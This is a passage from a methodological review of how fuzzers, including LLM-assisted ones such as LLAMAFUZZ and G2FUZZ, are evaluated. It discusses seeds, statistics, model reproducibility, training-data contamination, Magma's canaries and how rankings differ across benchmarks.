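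For the LLAMAFUZZ experiments on Magma, Zhang, Rong and colleagues replaced the benchmark's copy of AFL++ with a newer one, which makes the comparison with AFL++ fairer. But they ran Magma's versions of MOPT-AFL, honggfuzz and FairFuzz, so part of LLAMAFUZZ's larger lead over those three may come from improvements in AFL++.

### Starting inputs

The choice of seeds (starting inputs) can decide a comparison even when both tools get the same ones. When Klees and colleagues ran AFLFast and AFL on the program nm from an empty file, AFLFast produced more than 1,000 crashes, far more than AFL. When both tools started from a small non-empty file, AFLFast produced 24 crashes and AFL 23. They therefore recommend testing several sets of seeds, including an empty one.

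Tools sometimes start from different seeds. For a Python image library, the published files for PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for programs written in more than one language, include 58 seeds for PolyFuzz and 39 for a rival, Atheris. Schloegel and colleagues ran PolyFuzz on both sets. Before mutating any seeds, it covered 814 edges (jumps between blocks of code) with its own set and 218 with the Atheris set. PolyFuzz's developers replied that every fuzzer in their experiments had used the benchmark's seeds, but they had not kept those files, so nobody can check their claim.

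In the Magma experiments, LLAMAFUZZ, G2FUZZ and their rivals all started from the benchmark's default seeds. This is the right control, although LLAMAFUZZ's model had also been trained on thousands of other useful inputs. The extra files G2FUZZ adds are the feature being tested, so giving them to AFL++ would remove much of the difference between the tools. A more informative control would give AFL++ the same number of files from another source, such as the web. G2FUZZ might not win that comparison, because the files SeedAIchemy downloaded triggered more bugs than those from the first part of G2FUZZ.

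### How common are these faults?

Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers in 2018 and found problems in every one. In 11 papers, the trials lasted less than five or six hours. Only about a quarter counted bugs directly. Most gave few details about the starting inputs, or seeds, as if any seed would work equally well.

Schloegel and colleagues later reviewed 150 papers, chosen at random from 289 published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. The table shows how many had each problem.

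| Problem | Papers (of 150) |
|---|---|
| No measure of uncertainty | 109 |
| No statistical test | 94 |
| Fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment | 83 |
| Type of seeds not stated | 37 |
| At least one relevant recent fuzzer left out | 30 |
| Unequal computing resources | 8 |
| Different seeds for different tools | 8 |

Clear cases of unequal treatment were rare, but many papers gave too little information to tell. Schloegel and colleagues could not work out whether the tools had equal resources in 23 papers or equal starting inputs in 45. In four of the eight papers with unequal resources, the new tool got preparation time that the researchers didn't count, as LLAMAFUZZ did. Another 22 papers used the Mann-Whitney test with five trials or fewer, which is often too few to detect a real difference.

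The team also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm any paper's claims. But they had picked papers whose evaluations caught their attention, so the failure rate across fuzzing research is probably lower.

### An earlier wave of machine learning

Researchers have re-tested one earlier family of machine-learning fuzzers on a large scale. It began with *NEUZZ* (2018), which introduced a method called neural program smoothing. It works like this:

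1. Run an ordinary fuzzer for an hour to collect inputs, and record which branches each one covers.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the covered branches from the bytes of an input.
3. Choose a branch, and use the network to calculate which bytes most affect the prediction for it.
4. Mutate those bytes and run the target on the results.

NEUZZ and its successors, including PreFuzz, reported large gains over conventional fuzzers. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) tested these claims on 23 programs, with 30 trials of 24 hours for each fuzzer. The main experiment took more than 11 years of CPU time and five and a half years of GPU time.

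NEUZZ covered less code than plain AFL on 20 of the 23 programs, and PreFuzz on 18, although both had a graphics processor and AFL did not. NEUZZ and PreFuzz also found the fewest bugs. Nicolae and colleagues built an improved version on top of AFL++. It did better than NEUZZ and PreFuzz on 21 programs but usually worse than AFL++.

One reason was a flaw in the method. The network learned only about branches that some input had already covered, so it could not target new ones. On the PNG library, it also predicted almost the same coverage for every input.

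Another reason was how researchers had set up the earlier comparisons. The newer papers on the method had left out AFL++, the strongest conventional fuzzer in the re-test. Earlier studies also seem to have restarted the target program for every input and passed the input through a file. Professional users normally keep the program running and pass inputs through memory, which is much faster. When Nicolae and colleagues switched to the slower set-up on four programs, AFL++ lost between 56% and 84% of its coverage, while NEUZZ lost less than 10% on three of them and 44% on the fourth. The slower set-up takes away a conventional fuzzer's main advantage, its speed. Even with that set-up, they could not reproduce the reported lead of NEUZZ and PreFuzz over AFL.

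These results show that a series of published gains can disappear when someone else configures the baseline. LLM-assisted fuzzers won't necessarily fail too, because a language model has learned about file formats from a huge amount of text and code, while NEUZZ's network had only the inputs from one fuzzing run.

### Can others repeat an experiment with a language model?

Old fuzzers are often hard to run. Nicolae and colleagues had to patch NEUZZ and PreFuzz because some of the software these fuzzers relied on was no longer available. Hosted models, which run on their provider's servers, are a bigger problem because outsiders can't repair or preserve them. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier study of models that fix bugs. During that work, the provider deprecated a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the researchers had to finish their experiments with it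 before the deprecation date.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a provider can also change a model without changing its name. Park and Yun could not rule out that this had happened during their evaluation. The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Users can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word each time. Answers can still vary, partly because tiny rounding differences depend on what else the server is processing. LLAMAFUZZ ran at a temperature of 1, which deliberately makes the output random.

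Missing details also make experiments hard to repeat. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, lists unclear prompts among the barriers to repeating such work. It also found that the badges conferences award for shared code don't reliably mean that the code runs. FuzzJIT had two such badges. The set-up section of *SDLLMFuzz* reports identical hardware and "multiple runs" but doesn't name the model or give the number of trials, so nobody could repeat the experiment from that description.

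Saving the model's output solves part of the problem. Anyone who has the Python programs that G2FUZZ's model wrote can rerun the fuzzing without the model. FuzzPilot keeps a log of every strategy the model proposed and how it scored. These records let other researchers check whether the saved output helps a fuzzer, but not whether the model would produce equally good output again. That is easier to check for LLAMAFUZZ because anyone can download and keep Llama 2.

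Cost also limits testing. Park and Yun write that they needed more repetitions for statistical confidence but could not afford them. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025) limited some runs to five hours because of model fees. For a fair comparison with a rival tool, ChatAFL, the researchers switched their own tool to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

No one appears to have independently replicated the LLAMAFUZZ or G2FUZZ results on Magma. The nearest thing is a rerun by developers of a competing tool, such as the SeedAIchemy developers' test of the first part of G2FUZZ. Such reruns are useful, but developers have a reason to configure their own tool more carefully than a rival's.

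## Could the language model already know the planted bugs?

A conventional fuzzer such as AFL++ starts a trial with seeds and general mutation rules, but no bug reports. A language model's training data includes a large part of the public internet, where most of Magma's bugs have a catalogue entry, a published fix and often a developer discussion. When an LLM-assisted fuzzer triggers one of these bugs, the model may have worked out how to trigger it or drawn on published information about it. Researchers call the second case contamination, meaning that benchmark answers, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data or prompt.

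It can be hard to tell whether a model remembered a planted bug or worked it out from the code. CVE-2018-13785, a division by zero in libpng, is triggered only by an image with one particular width out of billions, and that number appears nowhere in the program. In Magma's original experiments, only three of the seven fuzzers triggered the bug. But Hazimeh and colleagues printed the number in their paper, so a model that trained on the paper could write a suitable file immediately. Success wouldn't prove that the model had remembered the number, because a good model could also calculate it from the code.

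Developers of conventional fuzzers can also adjust their tools until they do well on a public benchmark. Magma's makers hoped to limit this by regularly updating the programs. That doesn't help much against a language model that remembers the bugs, because the bugs stay the same. Even version 1.3 uses bugs from 2021 or earlier, which predate every model in the published Magma comparisons.

The benchmark is also easy to find. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, its public repository dates from 2019 and had 94 forks (copies made by other users) by March 2025. Papers that used the benchmark may also discuss individual bugs.

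### What each tool shows its model

A model could learn about the planted bugs in three ways. It may have memorized a bug during its original training. The tool's developers may have tuned it on inputs for the same programs. Or the tool may show it source code that contains Magma's canaries, which state the condition for each fault. The table lists what the model receives in six tools tested on Magma.

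| Tool | What the model gets | Does it see Magma's source code? |
|---|---|---|
| LLAMAFUZZ | An input and the name of its format | No |
| G2FUZZ | The name of a file format | No |
| SeedAIchemy | A request for web search queries | No |
| SeedSmith | The name of the faulty function and tools to search the code | Yes |
| AIJon | The patches that plant the bugs | Yes, with canaries |
| Locus | The code and the canary for one bug | Yes, with the canary |

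The models in the first three tools are given little more than a file format, so they seem unlikely to recall a bug from it. A model might still favour features of the format that it associates with past bugs.

### What a model remembers

Three kinds of knowledge from training can raise a model's Magma score, but they are not equally useful outside the benchmark. Knowledge of how TIFF files work can help test any program that reads them. Knowledge of one TIFF library's internals can help find new bugs in that library, but not in a company's private code. Knowledge of one old bug is nearly worthless in practice, because the developers fixed it years ago.

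*LibLMFuzz* (2025) reports direct evidence that models know particular libraries. A model writing harnesses for libraries it could see only in compiled form kept adding header files and data structures that nobody had given it, and these were often correct for the real library. Something similar may have happened on Magma. The agent in *Locus* had a map of which functions call which, but such maps can miss calls made through a pointer. For one bug in the TIFF library, the model identified the function missing from the map. *Locus* credits the model's learned knowledge, though the model may have worked out the answer from the code.

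Evidence about whether models remember test answers comes from benchmarks other than Magma. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They judged data leakage to be present in 15 papers, partly present in five and likely in 27. Those 47 papers were 65% of the total, and only ten of them discussed the leakage. The reviewers' example of likely leakage was a test set that was public before the model's training data ended, as Magma was for any recent model. Fuzzing papers had the fewest methodological problems on average, but that average left out the cases marked "likely".

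Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by fine-tuning models to recognise vulnerable functions, with some of the test examples included in the training data. Leaking 20% of the test data raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of vulnerable functions that the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

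The effect on a fuzzer would probably be smaller. In that experiment, the models trained directly on the test examples and only had to label functions. A model that saw a Magma bug somewhere in an enormous training set would also have to use what it remembered to produce an input that triggers the bug.

Comparing scores across benchmarks doesn't establish how much a model remembers. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites results in which models were much worse at detecting realistic vulnerabilities than those in synthetic test suites. The models may have memorised the synthetic suites, which have been public for years. But synthetic test cases can also contain clues that reveal the type of vulnerability, so a model could do well on them without memorising or analysing the code.

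Searching the training data is a more direct check. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) did this for 83 software-engineering benchmarks, using the public training data of the model StarCoder. A program flagged possible copies, and people checked them. This method can miss some copies, and outsiders can't use it when a company keeps its training data secret.

Researchers can instead look for signs in the model's behaviour, such as whether it assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that these signals can be weak in modern models and that small changes in wording can change the result. Neither kind of check appears to have a published result for Magma's bugs.

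LLAMAFUZZ and G2FUZZ barely beat their best rivals on Magma, so there has been little improvement so far for memorisation to explain. Contamination may matter more when researchers test stronger models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) states that larger models can memorise more text word for word. If a frontier model triggered twenty more bugs than AFL++, memorisation would be one of the first explanations to check.

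### LLAMAFUZZ's training inputs

Tuning is the main concern with LLAMAFUZZ. Zhang, Rong and colleagues collected its training inputs, including some that had crashed a program, from past FuzzBench experiments and AFL++ runs. They do not say which program versions these inputs came from.

FuzzBench and Magma share several programs. PHP appears in both the Magma and FuzzBench parts of the LLAMAFUZZ evaluation, and FuzzBench's standard collection also includes libpng, libxml2, OpenSSL and SQLite. If an older version of one of these programs had a bug that Magma later put back, an input that crashed the old version might also trigger the planted bug.

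As precautions, the researchers removed the seeds used in the evaluation from the training data and added noise to discourage the model from copying its examples. Removing the seeds does little about this problem, because every fuzzer in the comparison starts with them, so a model that repeated them would give LLAMAFUZZ no advantage. A training input that triggers a planted bug, or nearly does, could give it an advantage, and the paper reports no search for such inputs.

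To check whether LLAMAFUZZ was just replaying its training inputs, Zhang, Rong and colleagues gave AFL++ the same inputs. LLAMAFUZZ still covered more branches than AFL++ on eight of nine harnesses, so replay alone can't explain most of its coverage gains on those programs.

The test doesn't rule out partial replay. The researchers expected a model replaying its data to lose to AFL++ on every harness, but a model that copied some inputs and invented others could still win. The test also measured only coverage, so it could miss a replayed input that triggers a bug in code the fuzzer already covers.

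On two of the harnesses, AFL++ covered slightly less code with the training inputs than without them. The researchers say this may be chance, but they also take it as a sign that the training data did not overlap with the test data. On the other seven harnesses, however, AFL++ covered more code with the training inputs, so even if the training data did not contain the evaluation seeds, it clearly contained inputs that suited the programs being tested.

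On Magma, the concern is mainly about the three bugs that only LLAMAFUZZ triggered: SQL003, XML002 and XML006. A conventional fuzzer has since triggered SQL003 from ordinary seeds, so triggering that bug doesn't require a remembered input. XML006 is CVE-2017-9048, which had been public for about six years when Llama 2 came out. The model seems unlikely to have recalled the bug report, because LLAMAFUZZ uses a small model and asks it only to mutate a file. Zhang, Rong and colleagues attribute the result to the model's understanding of XML's structure. That is plausible, but a training input that already had the right structure could have produced the same result, and no experiment in the paper distinguishes between the two explanations.

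### Canaries in the source code

Magma's canaries contain no branches, so a fuzzer can't use coverage to measure how close it is to triggering a bug. But the canaries are part of the source code, as HexHive explains on the project's home page. A model with access to the code could search for the canary function's name to find the planted bugs, their locations and what triggers them.

This is an inference from Magma's design, and no published experiment appears to measure how much it helps a model. In the 2020 paper, Hazimeh and colleagues considered only leaks through the program's execution. SeedSmith's agent, which searches the source code, could find the canaries unless someone removed them first.

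*Locus* shows how a model can use a canary. The tool is meant for people who already know which fault they want to trigger, so it deliberately gives the canary to its model, o3-mini. The model starts from the canary's fault condition when writing checks to add to the program. For CVE-2013-6954, a buffer overflow in libpng, a three-line change made the directed fuzzer AFLGo eight times as fast. The experiment didn't include a comparison with a model that knew only the bug's location, so it can't show how much of the speedup came from the canary.

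Access to the canaries doesn't guarantee a better score. AIJon's models had it too, but the tool triggered four fewer bugs than AFL++. A tool also has to turn the fault condition into an input that triggers the bug, or into feedback that helps the fuzzer find one.

Directed fuzzers are legitimately given the location of the bug, and sometimes the fault condition too. But a visible canary reveals most of the answer to a tool that is supposed to find unknown bugs. Readers can interpret such a tool's Magma score only if they know whether the model's copy of the code contained canaries.

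### Published remedies and their costs

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* cites a survey of 572 code benchmarks released between 2014 and 2025, of which 82.5% did not address contamination.

One remedy is to count only bugs that became public after the model's cutoff, the date its training data ends. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used this rule for an AI agent that writes tests of a program's documented behaviour. They ran it on ten programs, including compilers and databases.

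Their main model, Claude Opus 5, has a cutoff of May 2026. When it found a bug that someone had reported before that cutoff, the researchers repeated the session with Claude Opus 4.8, whose cutoff is January 2026. They counted the bug only if the older model also found it and the first report came after January.

They also kept the agent from looking up answers. It had a copy of the code without the change history, and its only network access was to the model. It tried once to fetch a web page and failed.

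The researchers reported 180 bugs to developers. Other people had also reported 44 of these, after the training cutoff of the model that found them. These duplicates are useful evidence because other people found the bugs independently and the model can't have learned about them from those reports.

However, the rule can discard bugs that the model found without remembering them. If Opus 4.8 misses a bug that Opus 5 found, Opus 5 may have remembered it, but Opus 4.8 may also have missed it by chance or because it is a weaker model. The rule also excludes every bug reported before the older model's cutoff, which would rule out all 127 bugs in Magma 1.3.

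Newer bugs would solve this only for a while, because later models may train on the reports. The *Guidelines* warn that a benchmark based on cutoff dates needs continuous updates for this reason. Planting each new bug also takes manual work.

*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that test computers' security by attacking them, keeps the older vulnerabilities. It compares each model's scores on those disclosed before the model's cutoff with its scores on the rest. This requires no new experiments, but the two groups may differ in other ways. The second group also includes flaws that have no public catalogue entry, and these may be easier or harder than the others. Magma can't support this comparison for current models, because all of its bugs would be in the first group.

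Another option is to write new programs and keep them private. *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025) did this to study models that work out the conditions under which a piece of code runs correctly. The programs covered common operations such as arithmetic, sorting and searching. Programs written for a study are usually much smaller than a library like OpenSSL, and outsiders can't check results on code they can't see. The *Guidelines* add that private benchmarks require trust in their creators and a way to run tests without leaking the data. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, even restricted benchmarks can end up in training data indirectly, for instance when one model trains on another's output.

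Researchers can also ask the model not to use what it remembers. *LibLMFuzz* told its model not to assume anything about a function's parameters. The model stopped adding details from its training data, but it also seemed to become more cautious about working out data types from the evidence it had. The paper describes this as a subjective impression.

The *Guidelines* also recommend canary strings, which are unique markers that a benchmark's creators put in its files and are unrelated to Magma's canaries. If a model reproduces the marker, its training data probably included the benchmark. A marker can reveal contamination but not prevent it, and adding one to Magma now would not mark the copies people have already made.

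Finally, a program can generate new test cases that no model has seen. This requires a way to check the generated cases. Hazimeh and colleagues considered the idea for Magma but worried that generated programs would not resemble real ones. Adding artificial bugs to a real program can cause a similar problem. After 2,136 artificial bugs were added to *who*, one of the LAVA-M programs, only 5.3% of the compiled program was original working code. Fuzzers spent an average of 43% of their time on *who* running the code that checks for the bugs.

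## Do different benchmarks rank the same tools alike?

Different benchmarks often rank the same tools differently. MOPT-AFL triggered more bugs than any other fuzzer in Magma's original 24-hour experiments, but when the same researchers ran it on LAVA-M, it triggered only three of its more than 2,000 bugs. Rankings also change with the length of the trials and the benchmark's version, programs and seeds.

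### How the other suites get their bugs

LAVA-M consists of four small command-line tools with 2,265 artificial bugs, all of one type. Each bug makes the program access memory out of bounds if certain bytes of the input equal a fixed value.

The Cyber Grand Challenge programs come from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Hazimeh and colleagues count 131 programs with 590 bugs, all written for the contest. The bugs are more varied than Magma's, but the programs are much smaller and simpler than real software. Each known bug comes with an input that triggers it, but when a fuzzer crashes a program, the suite provides no way to tell which bug was responsible.

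Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *FixReverter*, automated the planting of more realistic bugs. They studied the fixes for 814 vulnerabilities, including 121 from Magma, and described three recurring patterns. The most common is a check that stops a function early if a value is unsafe. Their tool works in three steps:

1. Search a program for checks that match one of the patterns.
2. Analyse whether code further on could crash if the check were missing.
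3. Remove or weaken the check.

A check can match a pattern without having fixed a known bug, so nobody knows in advance whether removing it creates a bug that an input can trigger. The researchers planted 7,910 bugs in ten real programs this way. Over three 24-hour trials per program, five fuzzers together reached 1,927 of them (24%) and triggered 638 (8%). Only 219 were shown to cause a crash by themselves. Other crashes occurred only when two or three checks were missing at once.

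FuzzBench runs fuzzers on real open-source programs, mostly without planted bugs, and ranks them chiefly by coverage. Metzman, Arya and Szekeres (2020), in *FuzzBench*, launched it as a free Google service to make rigorous evaluation easy for researchers. Its coverage figures may contain errors. Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026), in *The Things That Count*, found problems at every stage of the analysis that could affect the reported numbers, and proposed experiments to measure how much they matter.

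### The same fuzzers on LAVA-M and Magma

Hazimeh and colleagues ran the same seven fuzzers on LAVA-M and on Magma, with ten 24-hour trials each. The table shows how many different bugs each of four fuzzers triggered across all ten trials. The last row covers Magma 1.0 as a whole.

| Target | Listed bugs | AFL++ | honggfuzz | MOPT-AFL | FairFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base64 | 44 | 48 | 33 | 0 | 3 |
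| md5sum | 57 | 40 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| uniq | 28 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| who | 2,136 | 819 | 750 | 1 | 1 |
| Magma 1.0 | 118 | 23 | 33 | 37 | 23 |

(LAVA-M's list of bugs must be incomplete, since AFL++ triggered more than the listed number in two programs.)

On LAVA-M, AFL++ came first and MOPT-AFL found almost nothing. On Magma, MOPT-AFL and honggfuzz were significantly better than all the others on three of the seven programs, while AFL++ triggered no more bugs than FairFuzz.

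The main reason is that LAVA-M rewards one skill, matching fixed values. Suppose a bug requires four bytes of the input to have a particular value. A fuzzer that changes those bytes at random has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of getting them right. If the fuzzer instead gets feedback when the first byte is correct, it can keep that byte and work on the second, and so on, needing at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. Honggfuzz gets this kind of feedback by replacing the functions that compare pieces of memory with its own versions. MOPT-AFL improves the choice of mutations, which barely helps when a guess is so unlikely to succeed.

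This doesn't explain every result. SymCC-AFL's solver should handle fixed values easily, but the tool triggered only four bugs in all of LAVA-M, and Hazimeh and colleagues don't say why.

The program `who` contains 94% of LAVA-M's listed bugs, so a tool's total for the suite mostly reflects its score on that program. This affects the size of the gaps between tools more than their order, because AFL++ came first on all four programs.

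The ability to match fixed values also helps on Magma. It helped honggfuzz trigger AAH007, a memory-handling bug in libpng, early and consistently, which the AFL-based fuzzers without a solver did not do. But few of Magma's bugs depend on this ability alone, so it affects the ranking much less.

A suite with one type of bug can also mislead developers about why their tool works. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) quotes a critique of a fuzzer that did extremely well on LAVA-M. Its developers had built it around gradient descent, a mathematical search method. According to the critique, most of the success came from an older technique that the fuzzer also used to extract fixed values.

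Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and on 16 programs from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that uses mostly artificial bugs. They showed that a fuzzer's score on such bugs can depend heavily on whether it has a dictionary, a list of values to insert into inputs. AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one made of constants from the target program. A ranking on artificial bugs may therefore depend on which fuzzers were given a dictionary, and most fuzzing papers don't report this.

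Most of the Rode0day bugs still depend on a single value in the input. Some others are triggered only when a formula combining three input values gives a particular result. The Rode0day bugs are not much harder to find than LAVA-M's. The researchers divided the programs into easy and hard by how long the fuzzers took. On the easy programs, the median time to find a bug was about one minute for LAVA-M and four minutes for Rode0day. Even on Rode0day's hard programs, it was only about three hours.

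One reason is that LAVA plants its bugs along paths that a known input already takes. In three of the Rode0day programs, 172 of the 204 artificial bugs were at most one jump away from code that fuzzers typically covered within an hour. Such a suite tests whether a fuzzer can satisfy a condition but reveals little about whether it can reach difficult parts of a program.

The programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and none of the fuzzers found any of them, even in runs of up to 28 days. This result exaggerates the difference in difficulty between planted and real bugs, because most of the real ones need a sanitizer to become visible, and the experiments didn't use one. Another 17, in the network tool tcpdump, required command-line options that were switched off. In one program, file, a later experiment with improved versions of AFL++ and honggfuzz occasionally found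 three of the four known bugs. In the database SQLite, however, the fuzzers were not close to triggering the known bugs, since they never covered about a third of the code blocks that the known triggering inputs execute.

### Longer trials and newer versions

In Magma's original 24-hour experiments, honggfuzz triggered bugs faster than MOPT-AFL, although MOPT-AFL triggered more in total. In the seven-day experiments, MOPT-AFL overtook it on speed as well, by triggering 11 further bugs after the first day that honggfuzz never triggered.

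LibFuzzer had a similar early advantage on the FixReverter suite. It found 75 crash-causing bugs in the first 45 minutes, but AFL and Eclipser had both passed it by the end of the day.

Long trials take a lot of computing time, and there is evidence that short ones can sometimes replace them. *Green Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Ounjai, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2023) produced rankings very close to those of FuzzBench, and did so 18 to 61 times faster. Its benchmark runs each fuzzer for only minutes at a time, but from thousands of different sets of seeds. Some of those sets may start a fuzzer at a point it would otherwise reach only after hours. FuzzBench's rankings are based on coverage, though, so the match doesn't show that short trials would have revealed MOPT-AFL's 11 late bugs.

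Magma's own rankings have changed between versions. In 2020, honggfuzz beat AFL++ by 33 bugs to 23, but when Hazimeh and colleagues tested version 1.3, AFL++ led by 40 to 28. The programs, the bugs and both fuzzers had all changed between the two experiments, so the reversal doesn't show that the new version favours AFL++. The team also doesn't state how many trials it ran on version 1.3, which affects any total over all trials.

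In the LLAMAFUZZ experiments on version 1.2, AFL++ was the only conventional fuzzer that the researchers had replaced with a newer copy. MOPT-AFL, honggfuzz and FairFuzz finished in the same order as in 2020, while AFL++ went from a tie with FairFuzz to first of the four. If the new programs and bugs had caused the reversal, the order of the other three would probably have changed too. The more likely cause is AFL++'s own improvements or a better configuration. To settle the question, someone would have to run the old and new copies of both fuzzers on both versions of Magma.

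### The programs and seeds in the suite

On the FixReverter suite, the tools ranked in the same overall order whether the researchers counted bugs reached, bugs triggered or bugs that caused a crash by themselves. By the last measure, AFL++ found 146 bugs, Eclipser 139, AFL 120, libFuzzer 115 and FairFuzz 108.

But the fuzzer that found the most bugs changed from program to program. LibFuzzer led on the colour-management library lcms, with 13 bugs to AFL++'s 11, and FairFuzz tied for first place on the network tool curl. Chance may explain some of these small leads, since each fuzzer had only three trials per program. Bundt and colleagues ran more trials and also found that the winner varied by program. QSYM, which combines mutation with a solver, found the most bugs on ten of the 16 Rode0day programs, and four other fuzzers shared first place on the remaining six.

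When each program has its own winner, the overall result depends on how the scores are combined. FuzzBench's *2024-06-19-prescientfuzz report* (2024) gives two overall rankings. One averages each fuzzer's coverage as a percentage of the best result on that program, and the other averages its rank. An invented example with two fuzzers and three programs shows how these can disagree:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Average score | Average rank |
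|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer A | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% | 1.33 |
| Fuzzer B | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99.3% | 1.67 |

Fuzzer A has the best average rank because it narrowly came first twice, but Fuzzer B never did badly and so has the best average score.

Wolff and colleagues tried to find out which properties of a benchmark determine how fuzzers rank. They ran AFL, AFL++, LibFuzzer and Entropic (a variant of LibFuzzer) on 11 FuzzBench programs, with 24 trials of one day each for every pairing of fuzzer and program. They drew a new random set of seeds for each trial and gave the same set to all four fuzzers, whereas an ordinary comparison starts every trial from the same seeds. They then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much different properties of the seeds and programs contributed to the rankings.

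Program size had the clearest effect on the rankings. Going from the smallest program to the largest raised AFL++ by about one place out of four and lowered LibFuzzer by about one place. LibFuzzer also did worse when the seeds already covered a lot of code, while AFL did better. Entropic's position hardly depended on any of the properties. These are average effects, and they could be reversed for individual programs. When the seeds covered more code, AFL++ did better relative to Entropic on an image library but worse on a library for capturing network traffic.

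Where the seeds come from can matter even on a single program. In a separate experiment on lcms, Wolff and colleagues compared seeds that LibFuzzer generated in earlier runs with seeds that AFL generated.

| Place | LibFuzzer's seeds | AFL's seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AFL++ | Entropic |
| 2 | Entropic | LibFuzzer |
| 3 | AFL | AFL++ |
| 4 | LibFuzzer | AFL |

A random AFL trial had an 85% chance of covering more code than a random LibFuzzer trial with LibFuzzer's seeds, but less than a 1% chance with AFL's seeds. A fuzzer probably gains less from inputs like those it would have produced anyway, so a benchmark that takes its seeds from one fuzzer's past runs can disadvantage similar fuzzers.

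Miao, Kummita and colleagues (2025) noticed that AFL++ covered more code than honggfuzz on one FuzzBench program and less on another, and suspected that the programs' structure was responsible. Real programs differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. For *Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, they therefore generated 153 artificial programs, each with one bug, and varied one feature at a time.

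To test this, they put a bug behind a series of nested conditions. With 12 levels of conditions, honggfuzz found the bug almost at once and AFL++ took about six seconds. With 16 levels, AFL++ was faster, taking no more than about 15 seconds, while honggfuzz took 2,423 seconds on average.

A shorter paper on the same work, *Program Feature-based Fuzzing Benchmarking* (Miao, 2025), calls AFL++ the fuzzer most sensitive to this kind of complexity. The correlation between the number of levels and the time to find the bug was 0.89 for AFL++ and 0.37 for honggfuzz. But this correlation measures how consistently the time rises, not how much. AFL++'s time rose steadily but by only a few seconds, while honggfuzz's jumped to 40 minutes, which matters far more in practice.

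Such programs can show why two fuzzers switch ranks, but they don't predict which will do better on a real library, where nested conditions are mixed with loops, checksums and other features.

### Which scores can be compared?

Tools can't be ranked by comparing bug counts from different suites, versions or trial lengths. For example, LLAMAFUZZ's 47 bugs on Magma 1.2 don't show that it is better than AFL++, which triggered 40 on version 1.3.

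The percentages of bugs triggered can't be compared directly across benchmarks. Five fuzzers triggered 8% of the bugs in the FixReverter suite, seven fuzzers triggered 36% of those in Magma 1.0, and AFL++ alone triggered 38% of those listed for the program `who`. The FixReverter bugs may be harder to trigger, but the 8% is also low because an automatic analysis chose the bugs, and an unknown number of them can't be triggered at all.

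The order of several tools can be compared across suites when one team ran them together, with the same settings, on each suite, which is why the contrast between LAVA-M and Magma is informative. Some disagreement is still expected from chance and from the choice of programs. Madadi and colleagues found that even two random halves of Magma can rank fuzzers differently, so a swap between two closely matched fuzzers from one suite to another may not be important. MOPT-AFL's fall from first place to three bugs is far too large to explain this way.

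Among the LLM-assisted fuzzers, G2FUZZ comes closest to such a test. Its developers compared it with AFL++ on three suites. G2FUZZ found 32 more bugs on UNIFUZZ and had the best average rank by coverage on FuzzBench, but it was barely ahead on Magma. Leading on all three suites is better evidence than any single score, but the size of the lead depended heavily on the suite. Part of the lead on UNIFUZZ may come from counting errors, because that suite distinguishes bugs by the function calls before a crash.

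Where suites disagree more seriously, results on programs like the user's own are more useful than an average over all the suites. Wolff and colleagues recommend AFL++, Entropic or AFL over LibFuzzer for medium-sized and large programs. On small programs with seeds that cover little code, they found that Entropic did best and LibFuzzer trailed by much less.

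## Can a suite built for fuzzers score an AI that reads code?

Magma can score a code-reading agent on the inputs it produces, but not on written bug reports, even correct ones. It also doesn't penalize false alarms or credit real bugs outside the planted list. These gaps matter little when comparing fuzzers, because they affect every fuzzer in much the same way, but they can badly distort a comparison between a fuzzer and an agent.

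### Which tools Magma accepts

Hazimeh and colleagues designed Magma only for fuzzers, while the Cyber Grand Challenge programs cover other bug-finding tools too. A tool has to run the target as an ordinary process with full access to the operating system so that Magma's monitor can read the canaries' counts. This requirement can exclude even some fuzzers. Driller explores the target partly inside an analysis engine that imitates the operating system, where the canaries may not work. Like Driller, SymCC-AFL analyses a program's conditions, but it qualifies because it runs the program normally.

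A code-reading agent can meet the rule if it finishes by writing an input file. SeedSmith's files met it for five Magma bugs. But if an agent only reports that a function never checks the length of a field, no canary executes and Magma records nothing, even if the report is right. Someone could compare the report with the list of planted bugs, but they would have to remove the canaries from the agent's copy of the code before the agent reads it, and then judge whether the report and the list describe the same fault.

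### False reports

When a fuzzer reports a crash, it supplies the input that caused the crash, and anyone can run that input again. The crash proves that something went wrong, though the fault may be in the harness. An AI agent's report may be only a written claim that somebody has to check.

A benchmark for agents therefore needs two numbers. Recall is the share of the known bugs that the tool found, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Here is an invented example with 100 planted bugs, in which every report that doesn't match a planted bug is wrong:

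| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 2,000 |
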